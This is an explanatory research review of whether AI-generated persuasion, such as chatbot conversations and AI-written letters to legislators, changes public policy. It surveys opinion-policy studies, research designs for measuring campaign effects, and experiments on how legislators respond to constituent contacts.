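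Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, followed the American states from 1936 to 2014 and found that the liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in the liberalism of its policies, especially on social issues. This makes it less likely that opinion was simply following policy, but a common cause, such as rising education, could still have changed opinion first and the law later.

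Caughey and Warshaw also found that changes in which party governed accounted for only a fraction of policy's response to public opinion. Much of the response seems to have come from officials already in office adapting to the public. They adapted gradually, and large shifts in policy built up from small ones over many years. A burst of AI persuasion that fades within weeks is therefore unlikely to change policy this way. A persistent slant in a widely used chatbot would be more likely to, though the eight-week covert experiment suggests that its effect on opinion could be very small.

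The slope also varies with salience, meaning how much attention an issue gets. In a 2012 study of 39 policies across the American states, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion on each policy in each state. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion and that salience was among the most important influences on how well the two matched. Yet state policy agreed with the majority only about half the time.

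Policy can respond strongly to public opinion and still often disagree with the majority. Suppose every state adopts a policy once 65% of its residents support it. More popular policies would be much more likely to become law, but majorities below 65% would not get the policy they want. A campaign that raised support from 64% to 66% would change the law, but one that raised it from 49% to 51% would not.

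Individual legislators may follow majorities somewhat more closely. Matsusaka (2024) collected 4,094 votes by state legislators on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can petition for a referendum to repeal a law. In the version published in the *Journal of Politics*, Matsusaka (2025) reports that legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time. These laws may be unusually contentious, though, since most laws never provoke a petition.

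The slope relating public support to policy may overstate the effect of AI persuasion. When support for a policy rises ordinarily, the rise often comes with news stories, donations, protests and calls to legislators' offices, and the slope includes any effect these had on policy. Private conversations with a chatbot might raise support by the same amount without any official noticing.

### When success lowers support

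In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public behaves like a thermostat. When the government does less than people want, they ask for more, and once it has done more, they ask for less. He tested the idea on American opinion about defence and social spending. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of a policy that people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they would ask for.

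Suppose residents want their city to spend $10 million a year on parks (P*) and it spends $8 million, so the gap, R, is $2 million. An AI campaign persuades them that $11 million would be better, which raises R to $3 million. The council then raises spending to $11 million, and R falls to zero. Pollsters usually ask whether the government should spend more, less or the same, which measures R, not P*. Their polls would find strong demand for more spending before the campaign and none after the council's decision. Anyone comparing the two results might conclude that the campaign had backfired, even though the council adopted the spending level it promoted.

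This can also distort estimates of the opinion-policy slope. If researchers measure opinion after the decision, the places that spent the most may show the least demand for more spending, and the estimated slope can be negative. The problem is smaller for questions about a single yes-or-no proposal, such as whether to legalise a drug, and it arises only when people notice what the government has done.

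### When voters decide directly

A vote turns opinion into a decision at a fixed threshold, so a small shift in opinion usually leaves the outcome unchanged but occasionally reverses it. To estimate how often, suppose the margin between Yes and No in a hypothetical referendum is roughly normal (bell-shaped) around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About two-thirds of such referendums would end within 10 points of a tie.

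If a campaign moves 1% of all voters from No to Yes, Yes gains a point and No loses one, and the margin shifts by 2 points. This flips the result only if Yes would otherwise have lost by less than 2 points. The chance of that is

Φ(2 ÷ 10) − Φ(0) = 0.579 − 0.500 ≈ 8%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below z standard deviations above its average. The chance that Yes wins rises from 50% to 58%, about 17 times the 0.46-point gain from the same change in opinion in Gilens and Page's data.

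But few campaigns reach everybody. If this one reaches a tenth of voters and moves 1% of those, it moves 0.1% of the electorate, and the chance of flipping the result falls to 0.8%. To bring that chance back to 8%, it would have to move 10% of the voters it reached. The table shows that the closeness of the contest matters at least as much.

| What the campaign does | Shift in the margin | Chance of flipping the result |
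|---|---|---|
| Switches 1% of all voters | 2 points | 8% |
| Reaches a tenth of voters and switches 1% of them | 0.2 points | 0.8% |
| Brings out extra supporters equal to 1% of voters | About 1 point | 4% |
| Switches 1% of all voters when polls show a tie, with a standard deviation of 4 points | 2 points | 19% |
| Switches 1% of all voters when polls show its side losing by 10, with a standard deviation of 4 points | 2 points | 1.7% |

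These figures refer to the net shift after any campaign by the other side. An election between candidates adds another step before any law changes, because the winner still has to adopt a policy that the loser would not have.

### The Massachusetts ballot measure

Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on Question 4, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs. Support for a ballot measure is more directly tied to a law than most attitudes measured in AI persuasion experiments. Participants rated their support from 0 (strongly No) to 100 (strongly Yes), explained their views in writing and then talked to a chatbot. The researchers assigned the chatbots based on participants' initial ratings, since someone already at 95 has little room to become more favourable.

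| Starting support | Comparison | Participants | Difference in support afterwards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Pro-Yes chatbot against a control chatbot | 99 | 14.8 points higher (6.0 to 23.7) |
| 20 to 80 | Pro-Yes chatbot against a pro-No chatbot | 193 | 22.7 points higher (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Above 80 | Pro-No chatbot against a control chatbot | 209 | 5.6 points lower (2.3 to 8.9) |

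The middle group's figure again combines two opposing chatbots. If they were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points. That is still large compared with the 2.9-point gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots in the presidential experiment, which used a similar scale. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, also note that the ballot-measure effects were larger than those on candidates. Voters had presumably heard far less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. The effects were fairly specific to the subject. Support for legalising drugs in general moved by 4 to 9 points, and support for legalising cannabis didn't detectably change.

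None of this shows how many votes a chatbot would have changed. Lin and colleagues analysed vote choice and turnout in their candidate experiments, but for Question 4 they reported only attitudes, which can shift a lot without changing a person's vote. Someone who started at 15 on the 100-point scale and moved by the average amount for strong opponents would end at about 30 and presumably still vote No.

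The participants were also much more supportive of the measure than the electorate was. About 42% of them started above 80 and only 20% started below 20, yet Massachusetts voters rejected Question 4 by about 57% to 43%. To reverse that result, more than 7% of all voters would have had to switch from No to Yes. A campaign that reached a random tenth of voters could not have changed the outcome even if it had converted every No voter it reached, because they would have made up only 5.7% of all voters.

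## Which research designs can show that a campaign changed a policy?

Suppose an advocacy group runs AI campaigns for a leaf-blower ban in 20 cities, and 12 of those cities pass one. Among 80 similar cities without a campaign, 16 do. The pass rate is 60% with a campaign and 20% without, but the campaigns may have caused none of that 40-percentage-point difference if the group picked the 20 cities because their councils were already leaning towards a ban.

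Campaigns have reason to pick fights they expect to win, since their money is limited and donors like victories. This can make them look more effective than they are. Selection can also hide an effect: if a trade association spends only when it expects to lose, its spending will appear to cause defeats even if it helps. Researchers can adjust for factors they can measure, such as which party controls the council, but campaigners often know things that no dataset records, such as what a councillor told them privately.

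Campaigns also rarely act alone. Doctors may be lobbying for the ban and landscapers against it, each responding to the other. Often there is only one decision to study, so there is no pass rate to compare. In that case researchers mostly have to rely on process tracing, which tests rival explanations against the documents, timing and testimony surrounding the decision. When there are many decisions, researchers can look for differences in exposure to the campaign that the campaigners didn't choose, or create such differences themselves.

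### Persuading mayors at random

The cleanest way to deal with selection is to choose at random which governments receive the persuasion. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Research Affects Policy* with 1,818 Brazilian towns whose mayors were attending a convention run by the national confederation of municipalities in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue and didn't invite the other 937. An instructor presented studies showing that more people pay their taxes on time after a reminder letter from the town, and each mayor left with a printed summary.

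Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask whether they sent reminders, and 81% of the towns answered. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of respondents said their town did. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points. Since 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, the effect of an invitation (the intent-to-treat effect) was about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3).

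This is rare direct evidence that persuading officials can change policy, but it is imprecise. The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21. Two checks make the result more credible. Tax officials, who hadn't attended the session and had less reason to please its organisers, reported about the same effect as mayors. The session also had no detectable effect on towns' use of online procurement, which it hadn't covered.

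It was also an easy policy to persuade mayors to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, the mayors already wanted more revenue, and a Brazilian mayor can adopt such a policy without winning a vote. The information also came from an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation might have worked as well as the evidence did, and that a more expensive or divisive policy might have been harder to change. A similar experiment could easily replace the instructor with a chatbot, but it would be harder to find several hundred mayors willing to talk to it. If the chatbot argued for a contested policy, the residents of those towns would also have to live under any policy that resulted.

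### Fox News and the channel number

In the Brazilian experiment, the invitation was an instrument, a source of near-random variation in exposure to a message. Researchers can sometimes find an instrument that nobody designed. In *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government*, Ash and Galletta (2023) used the channel number of Fox News, a conservative American television network. Cable companies generally gave new channels the next free number, so Fox ended up in the 20s in some places and near 100 in others. People who flick upwards from channel 1 are more likely to stop at Fox if its number is low.

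Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, had used the same instrument to study elections. They estimated that Fox raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among viewers who watched an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its channel position. Ash and Galletta extended the method from elections to local governments' taxes and spending.

An instrument produces an estimate in two steps. In an earlier draft under the same title, Galletta and Ash (2019) compared 2,334 counties, measuring exposure as Fox's ratings minus those of MSNBC, a liberal network. The "first stage" tests whether channel position affects viewing. When Fox's position improved by about 14 channels relative to MSNBC's, its ratings lead grew by 0.088 standard deviations. That is a small change but a reliable one, with an F-statistic of 33 against a common minimum of 10. The next step is to test whether channel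 position affects budgets. The same 14 channels lowered local government revenue per person by 1.4% and spending by 0.7%. Dividing one step by the other gives the effect of viewing itself:

−1.4% ÷ 0.088 ≈ −16% of revenue for each standard deviation of the ratings gap.

The published version uses Fox's channel position alone. In its online appendix, Galletta and Ash report that when Fox's channel number is about 12 higher, and Fox is therefore watched less, revenue is about 1.2% higher and spending 1.4% higher. The 1.4% is safer to quote than the estimate for a full standard deviation, because channel numbers never moved the ratings by nearly that much. In the average county, 1.2% of revenue was about $50 per person per year. An effect this large is more plausible given that the few minutes of Fox watched per week is an average that includes people who never watch it, and that the network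 had been on air for a decade by 2007, the year of the budgets.

The division is valid only if channel position affects budgets solely through what people watch, which is called the *exclusion assumption*. If conservative towns had tended to give Fox a low number, the estimate would partly measure their conservatism. Galletta and Ash found no relationship between channel position and the counties' 1992 budgets, their vote in the 1996 presidential election, or their budget trends between 1977 and 1997. These checks matter because a weak first stage magnifies errors. If channel position were linked to a 0.5% fall in revenue for a reason unrelated to viewing, dividing by 0.088 would produce an error of nearly 6%.

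When Galletta and Ash's draft repeated the revenue analysis for each of the 50 most-watched channels, Fox's position had the second most negative effect. Nickelodeon, a children's channel, had the most negative, and the Disney Channel and Cartoon Network were also near the top. Children's programming presumably doesn't lead to property tax cuts, so channel numbers may reflect something else about a place. If Fox were no different from the other channels, it would have had about a 4% chance of landing in the top two. That still favours a real effect, but less strongly than the draft's main significance test, which puts the probability of such a result by chance below 0.1%. The Fox estimate did hold up after an adjustment for the main patterns in other channels' positions.

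An ordinary comparison of counties with more and less Fox viewing would have found no effect. Conservative places should watch more Fox and have smaller budgets, but this selection problem would exaggerate the effect rather than hide it. Galletta and Ash suggest that the instrument's estimate mainly reflects counties where channel numbers influence viewing most, probably because people there have weaker political views. Noisy ratings data could also have hidden a relationship in the ordinary comparison.

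How Fox News affected local budgets is less certain than the effect itself. In their 2019 draft, Ash and Galletta ruled out a change in who won local elections, based on only 97 mayoral races between a Republican and a Democrat. They thought it more likely that voters' preferences had changed. Where Fox had a better channel position, Texans gave more support to tax-cutting ballot measures in 2007, but not in 1997, when the network was new. In the published version, they keep the finding on preferences but now conclude that Fox did improve local Republicans' chances of winning, and that it also changed what politicians campaigned on.

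### Is there a channel number for AI?

To do the same for AI, researchers would need something that exposes some places to more AI persuasion than others for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as a staggered release. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with AI, and it reached the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool, as they had before its release.

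The typical petition became about 54 words longer, an increase of half, and independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool considerably more persuasive. But they didn't attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to 1.3), and the share reaching ten signatures didn't improve. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they didn't write themselves.

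Australians could already use ChatGPT to write petitions, which might have biased the comparison. The researchers argue that such outside use was similar in all four countries, and their detection method found similar levels of it before the release. Outside use would be a more serious problem for a new release in 2026, because so many people now have a capable chatbot from another company. Eleven weeks is also too short to see whether most petitions change a law.

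Outages and bans are usually shorter still. Italy blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares programmers' work in the four business days before the ban with the four after the following weekend. That may be long enough to see a change in someone's code, but a legislature might not hold a single relevant vote in that time. Longer bans give people time to find a way round them. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of papers, and found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. A researcher who treated those countries as unexposed would have used the more exposed group as the control.

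Default settings look more promising, because people often leave them alone, as they do with channel numbers. A company could randomly assign cities to chatbots that search different sets of news sources by default. But companies normally change a default for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Slanting a default for a political experiment would itself be covert persuasion. Access to a tool can also have effects apart from its use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) used random access to an AI assistant as an instrument for its use by Alibaba's customer service staff. One concern was that access might affect staff even when they ignored the assistant's suggestions.

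Chatbots also work better in some languages than in others. A sudden improvement in one language would be a better instrument than the permanent gap, because speakers of different languages tend to have different newspapers, incomes and governments, any of which could affect policy. People's past habits are another possible instrument. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) predicts which American households would take up ChatGPT from how much of their browsing in 2021 was on sites that ChatGPT could later replace. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so it couldn't have influenced which sites they chose. But places with many students and programmers may have changed politically since 2021 for other reasons.

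A deeper problem is that most of these instruments change how much people use AI, not which way it pushes them. Fox News has a consistent slant, so when people watch more of it, they get more conservative persuasion. But if a new chatbot helps the leaf-blower campaign and the landscapers equally, the ban may be no more likely to pass, even if either side would have gained a lot from being the only one to use it. A study using an instrument for access would find no effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI campaigns don't work.

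### How many decisions would it take?

Suppose researchers could randomly assign campaigns to governments, each of which makes one independent decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

decisions in each group, where p₁ is the chance of adoption without the campaign and p₂ is the chance with it.

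| Rise in the chance of adoption | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | about 350 |
| 30% to 35% | about 1,400 |
| 30% to 31% | about 33,000 |
| 30% to 30.5% | about 130,000 |

The last row is the effect that Gilens and Page's data would suggest for a campaign that raised public support by one point. There are fewer than 200 national parliaments and only 50 American state legislatures, and Gilens and Page had only 1,779 proposals. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, but an experiment that used all of them could reliably detect only a rise of about 3.5 points or more.

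By the same formula, Hjort and colleagues would have needed about 2,300 towns in each group to reliably detect the four-point effect of an invitation. They had about 900. If the true effect was four points, an experiment with their precision would have missed it about half the time. When studies like this do find a statistically significant effect, they also tend to overestimate it, because only large estimates reach significance.

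Counting bills instead of legislatures helps less than it might seem to. Suppose researchers randomly choose 25 states for a campaign and follow 1,400 bills in each of the 50 states, or 70,000 in total. Bills in the same state share a governor, a majority party and a budget, so their fates are linked. If the correlation between two bills in the same state is only 0.01, the 70,000 bills carry as much information as

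70,000 ÷ (1 + 1,399 × 0.01) ≈ 4,700

independent ones. Following more bills could never raise this above 5,000. The Change.org study had a similar problem. Its main analysis covered about 280,000 petitions, but the interval for comments was still nearly eight points wide, because the study compared weekly figures from only a few countries.

Effects this small are hard to detect even in experiments on citizens. Velez and colleagues estimated a one-point effect for covert persuasion, but they would have needed about 37,000 people instead of 2,566 to detect it reliably.

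A better outcome measure can make up for some of the shortage. A budget can show an effect as small as 1%, while a yes-or-no vote shows one only if the campaign changes the result. Budgets also change slowly, so adjusting for past budgets removes much of the variation between places. This is how Galletta and Ash could detect a 1.4% change with about 2,300 counties. Campaigns about how much to spend are therefore easier to evaluate than campaigns about whether to ban something.

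### Officials talk to each other

Randomisation works well only if persuading one official does not influence the others. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 40% support a bill. A campaign sends AI-written messages to 50 members chosen at random, which raises support among them to 50%. They talk to their colleagues, and support among the other 50 rises to 44%. Comparing the two groups would put the campaign's effect at 6 percentage points, although it raised support by 10 points among the members who received messages.

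The message raised support among its recipients by ten points, from 40% to 50%, and support among the other members rose by four, to 44%. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of only six points, although support in the whole chamber rose by seven, from 40% to 47%. The comparison understates the campaign's effect because of spillover, an effect on people whom the campaign didn't target. Spillover can also make a campaign look stronger than it was. If the other members resent the campaign and their support falls to 36%, the comparison gives 14 points, although support in the chamber rose by only three.

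Researchers can measure spillover between members by varying the share they contact in each legislature. They might contact nobody in some legislatures, a quarter of the members in others and three-quarters in the rest. They can then compare members who got no message but whose colleagues did with members of legislatures where nobody was contacted. The number of legislatures limits the precision of this comparison. An experiment that randomises messages within one legislature can still show whether individual members change their votes, but it can't show whether the campaign changed the policy, because all the members vote on the same bill and there is no second outcome for comparison.

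Hjort and colleagues avoided part of this problem by randomising whole towns. The session made mayors' beliefs about reminder letters more accurate, and those of their tax officials too. This spillover counted as part of the effect because the mayor and the officials were in the same town. But spillover between towns was still possible, because the mayors were all at a convention where many spent their free time networking. If some who attended the session told uninvited mayors about it, the true effect was larger than the estimate.

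### Can a poll or a petition stand in for a policy?

Because policy decisions are scarce, researchers often measure an intermediate outcome, such as a signed petition or a bill's sponsorship. This gives the right answer if the campaign affects policy only through that outcome, and if officials give a change caused by the campaign as much weight as one that arose on its own. An outcome can predict policy in ordinary times without meeting these conditions. For example, councils might have passed bans when they received 500 letters because that many letters showed that many residents cared. If AI lets people write letters with almost no effort, 500 letters may be much weaker evidence of concern, and councils may learn to ignore them.

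Corpus and colleagues found a change of this kind on Change.org. Before the AI tool arrived, better-written and more persuasive petitions tended to attract more support. Afterwards, the relationship weakened or reversed. Anyone who used the older data to predict signatures from writing quality would have expected the tool to increase them.

Attitude change was only weakly linked to petition signing when Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies. The best strategy was more than ten times as effective as the worst at changing attitudes, but only about one and a half times as effective when the strategies were compared by signatures. If attitudes don't reliably predict whether people will sign a petition a minute later, there is little reason to trust them to predict whether a law will change.

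Some comparisons of persuasiveness hold for behaviour as well as attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI beat professional canvassers at raising real money for charity as well as at changing minds. Attitude measures may therefore be good enough to distinguish a much more persuasive system from a less persuasive one, but too crude to choose between similar chatbots. However, donating to charity is still very different from changing a policy.

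Outcomes closer to policy can also be unreliable. Change.org lets people mark their own petitions as victories, but they did so for only 1.38% of the petitions that Corpus and colleagues collected, and some of those had no signatures. Ideally, researchers would test a stand-in measure in a setting where they can also observe decisions before relying on it. The Brazilian experiment is one of the few that measured both. Mayors' and officials' beliefs became more accurate and more towns sent letters, but to estimate how much of the increase in letters came from the change in beliefs, Hjort and colleagues had to assume that the session worked through beliefs alone.

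### The designs compared

| Design | What it identifies | What it needs | Used on AI-generated persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise citizens | Effects on opinions and simple actions | Thousands of people, and more for effects of a point or two | Yes, by Velez and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues among others |
| Randomise individual officials | Effects on their replies, positions or votes | Many officials and little spillover between them | Yes, for replies to AI-written emails |
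| Randomise whole governments, as Hjort and colleagues did | The effect on whether they adopt a policy | Hundreds or thousands of similar governments, and a partner who can reach them | Apparently not |
| Find an instrument, as Ash and Galletta did | The effect in places where the instrument changed exposure | Near-random exposure to a *slanted* message, and no other route to policy | Not for policy, though researchers have used instruments for AI use |
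| Compare early and late releases | The effect of a tool's arrival on a whole place | Parallel trends, and few substitutes for the tool | For petitions, by Corpus and colleagues, but not for policy |
| Randomise news stories | Effects on public attention and discussion | Cooperation from news outlets | Apparently not |
| Process tracing and text comparison | The likeliest explanation of a single decision | Documents, dates and people willing to talk | Partly, for comment campaigns |

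## Do messages written by AI change what legislators do?

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI-written messages change how legislators vote. The main experiment with such messages counted replies and used a language model from 2020. Experiments with emails and phone calls from people have measured votes, and in two of them a few contacts from constituents seem to have raised support for a bill by 12 to 20 percentage points. An AI campaign might have similar effects only while legislators believe its messages come from real constituents, and they have reason to doubt that now that AI makes such messages easy to produce.

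### The GPT-3 experiment

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators could tell AI-written letters from human-written ones. They describe the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings. Undergraduates wrote letters taking a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, then wrote new letters imitating them. A program sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's.

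*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of emails written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, a statistically significant difference. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though not by a detectable amount, and about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

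Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office thought the message was genuine, since a busy legislator has little reason to answer a robot. Replies are a reasonable measure of whether a message passes as real, but they don't show whether it affected a vote, because a legislator can answer a letter politely and then vote the other way. The comparison was also fairly easy for GPT-3, because the human letters were written by students for a research project and may have seemed just as generic. The experiment didn't compare either kind of letter with one from a voter who had a personal reason to write.

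Some legislators later told the researchers how they spotted fakes. The letters didn't mention anything local, and legislators in small districts didn't recognize the names. One email introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. A current model would rarely make that mistake, and it can add local details if someone supplies them. Legislators in small districts could still spot a fake by its unfamiliar name, unless the campaign used the names of real residents.

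No later field experiment seems to have repeated the test with a current model. A repeat would also be harder to interpret because a reply may no longer mean that a person read the email. Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reports that Kansas has no rule against legislators using chatbots to answer constituents.

### Experiments that measured votes

In an experiment published in 2009, political scientist Daniel Bergan had volunteers email randomly chosen New Hampshire state legislators in favour of a bill. According to *Writing your representatives*, a review of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, these legislators received about three emails each and were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The review describes the result as statistically significant, but at the usual 5% level, the 95% confidence interval could still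 stretch from just above zero to almost 40 points.

Bergan then ran a similar experiment in Michigan with Richard Cole, during a 2011 campaign for a law requiring every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office straight away. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 over two weeks (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). They estimate that being targeted raised a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points (Bergan and Cole 2014, *Call Your Legislator*).

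That estimate is imprecise too, because Michigan has only 148 legislators. If 80% of them supported the bill and half of them received calls, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Bergan and Cole improved on a simple comparison by adjusting for legislators' past votes and other characteristics, and *Writing your representatives* reports that the effect was statistically significant. The effect could still be much smaller than 12 points.

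Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Bergan suggests that even a handful of calls may be enough, because state legislators hear from so few people on most issues. AI's main advantage is volume, so if the first 20 messages produce most of the effect, a campaign gains little from being able to send 20,000.

The third experiment gave legislators better information about all their constituents. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their district.

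The survey results may also have influenced colleagues who didn't receive them. In a correction, *Information Spillovers* (2017), Alexander Coppock withdrew his 2014 conclusion that they had, because his analysis contained a coding error. That analysis had also put the total effect at nearly twice Butler and Nickerson's estimate. The corrected model estimates that receiving the results lowered support for the spending bill by 25 points (95% interval from a fall of 62.5 to a rise of 17.5), and that influence through colleagues lowered it by 15 points (interval from a fall of 32.5 to a rise of 20).

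These intervals show how little anyone can learn about spillover from one state's legislature. They don't refute Butler and Nickerson's finding, because they come from a different model and concern support for the bill rather than agreement with the district.

### From constituents to chatbots

Legislators in all three states learned something about what their constituents wanted, and some apparently voted differently because of it. In terms of the six routes to policy, the experiments changed perceived public opinion without changing public opinion itself, and a forged letter could in principle do the same.

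Nobody has shown that an email's effect on votes is proportional to its chance of getting a reply, but using these results to estimate how much AI-written emails change votes requires assuming so. It also requires assuming that legislators who receive forged letters never check who sent them. GPT-3's emails got 89% as many replies as the students' emails did (15.4 ÷ 17.3). Under these assumptions, they would have 89% as much effect on votes as the New Hampshire volunteers' emails, raising support for a bill by about 18 points.

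New Hampshire's legislators also represent unusually few people, about 3,000 each according to *Writing your representatives*, so three emails amount to one for every thousand residents. A member of the US House of Representatives has roughly 760,000 constituents, so the same proportion would be 760 emails. The review cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for members of Congress in 2013, so even 760 emails might not stand out.

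A chatbot could do the job the consulting firm did in the Michigan campaign, finding sympathetic voters and connecting them to their legislator. This would require no forgery, because the legislator would hear from real constituents. In the petition experiments, chatbots were good at getting people who already agreed to sign, although calling a politician takes more nerve than signing a petition. The legislator could still get a misleading impression, because the Michigan firm connected only people who agreed to support the bill, and legislators couldn't know how many had declined.

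Votes may also change without changing policy. If a campaign raised support by 12 percentage points across Michigan's 110-seat lower house, it would gain about 13 votes, enough to decide a close vote. But constituents' calls probably matter most on bills that get little public attention, and many of those pass easily anyway. Bergan expects smaller effects on prominent issues that divide the parties.

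### Why lobbyists had less success

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with lobbyists working on real bills and budget items. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information, such as how a grant programme worked and how many applications it had turned down. The experiments measured whether legislators showed public support by cosponsoring a bill or tweeting in favour of a programme, but not how they voted.

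| Who gave the information | Legislators | Outcome | Support without it | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans, in person | 81 in a southern state | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus, in person | The same 81 | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | +4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| A college's lobbyist, by email | 210 in a northern state | Tweet | 2.9% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
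| The same lobbyist a year later, by email and post | 206 | Tweet | 3.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| The president of a college association, by email | 196 | Tweet | 0% | None, as nobody tweeted |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, and the intervals rule out anything close to 12 points. But only about 3% of legislators tweeted without the information, so a 12-point effect would be enormous. In the two experiments with the college's lobbyist, legislators in the control group also received an email asking them to tweet, so the comparison shows only whether adding a page of research helped.

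Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information is influential when it comes from a staffer, but their own data support this only weakly. In the raw figures, the staffer raised cosponsorship by more than ten points, but two popular bills were, by chance, unusually common in his group. Adjusting for this reduces the estimate to four points, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Stronger support comes from an experiment Zelizer ran with the same staffer a year earlier, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points.

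Lobbyists and constituents also tell legislators different things. A page about a grant programme contains facts about policy, while 20 phone calls show that voters are paying attention, which matters to legislators who want to keep their seats. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (2020) that compared senders more directly. A call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

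The outcomes measured may also explain some of the difference. Legislators normally have to vote on a bill either way, and a few phone calls may decide how they vote. Cosponsoring or tweeting is extra work that most legislators skip. The lobbyists also arrived late, when the content of the bills was mostly settled, and Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more while legislators are still drafting. Chance could account for the rest.

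If the sender is what matters, AI-written messages should work poorly when they come openly from a lobby group and better when they seem to come from voters, which would give AI campaigns a strong incentive to pose as constituents. Lobbyists also have methods that are harder to automate. Grose and colleagues found that lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner.

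### When letters cost nothing

The Brookings article argues that letters have told politicians what people care about partly because they take effort to write. An invented example shows how much weaker that evidence becomes when AI removes the effort. A councillor thinks there is a 20% chance that many residents care about leaf blowers. If many do, the chance of her getting 50 letters this month is 60%. If few do, it is 5%. When 50 letters arrive, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that many residents care:

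(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 75%.

Now add a 50% chance that somebody uses AI to send 50 convincing letters whatever the residents think. The councillor will then get at least 50 letters with a probability of 80% if many residents care (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50) and 52.5% if few do (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.50). The calculation becomes

(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.525) ≈ 28%.

The letters used to raise a legislator's estimate from 20% to 75%, but now they raise it only to 28%. If she hasn't realised that AI letters are possible, her estimate will still rise to 75%, and the fake campaign will fool her. AI-written letters should therefore work best early on, before officials learn to expect them.

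Residents who write their own letters lose influence too, because the councillor can't tell their letters from the fakes. This can happen even if nobody sends a fake. If she believes there is a 10% chance of an AI campaign, 50 genuine letters raise her estimate to 52% instead of 75%.

A legislator could respond to AI-written messages by relying on evidence that is harder to fake. The Brookings article suggests district polls and more frequent town meetings. But polls cost money, and meetings favour people with free evenings. Residents who can only send an email may lose influence, while organised groups that can fill a room keep theirs.

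Software that detects AI writing would be of limited help. The Brookings article put the accuracy of such tools at close to 90% in 2023. If a tool is right 90% of the time about both kinds of letter, and a tenth of the letters are AI-written, half the letters it flags will be from people who wrote their own. Newer detectors make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect one would show only how a letter was written, so it couldn't distinguish a resident who asked a chatbot to tidy up a sincere complaint from a forger.

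### Are officials already discounting their mail?

Legislators had reasons to discount email long before chatbots. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, Cluverius (2017) notes that sending 10,000 emails costs an organiser about the same as sending 100. He expected legislators to stop treating volume as a sign of public concern and to judge messages by whether they trusted the source. In his survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to less prominent ones.

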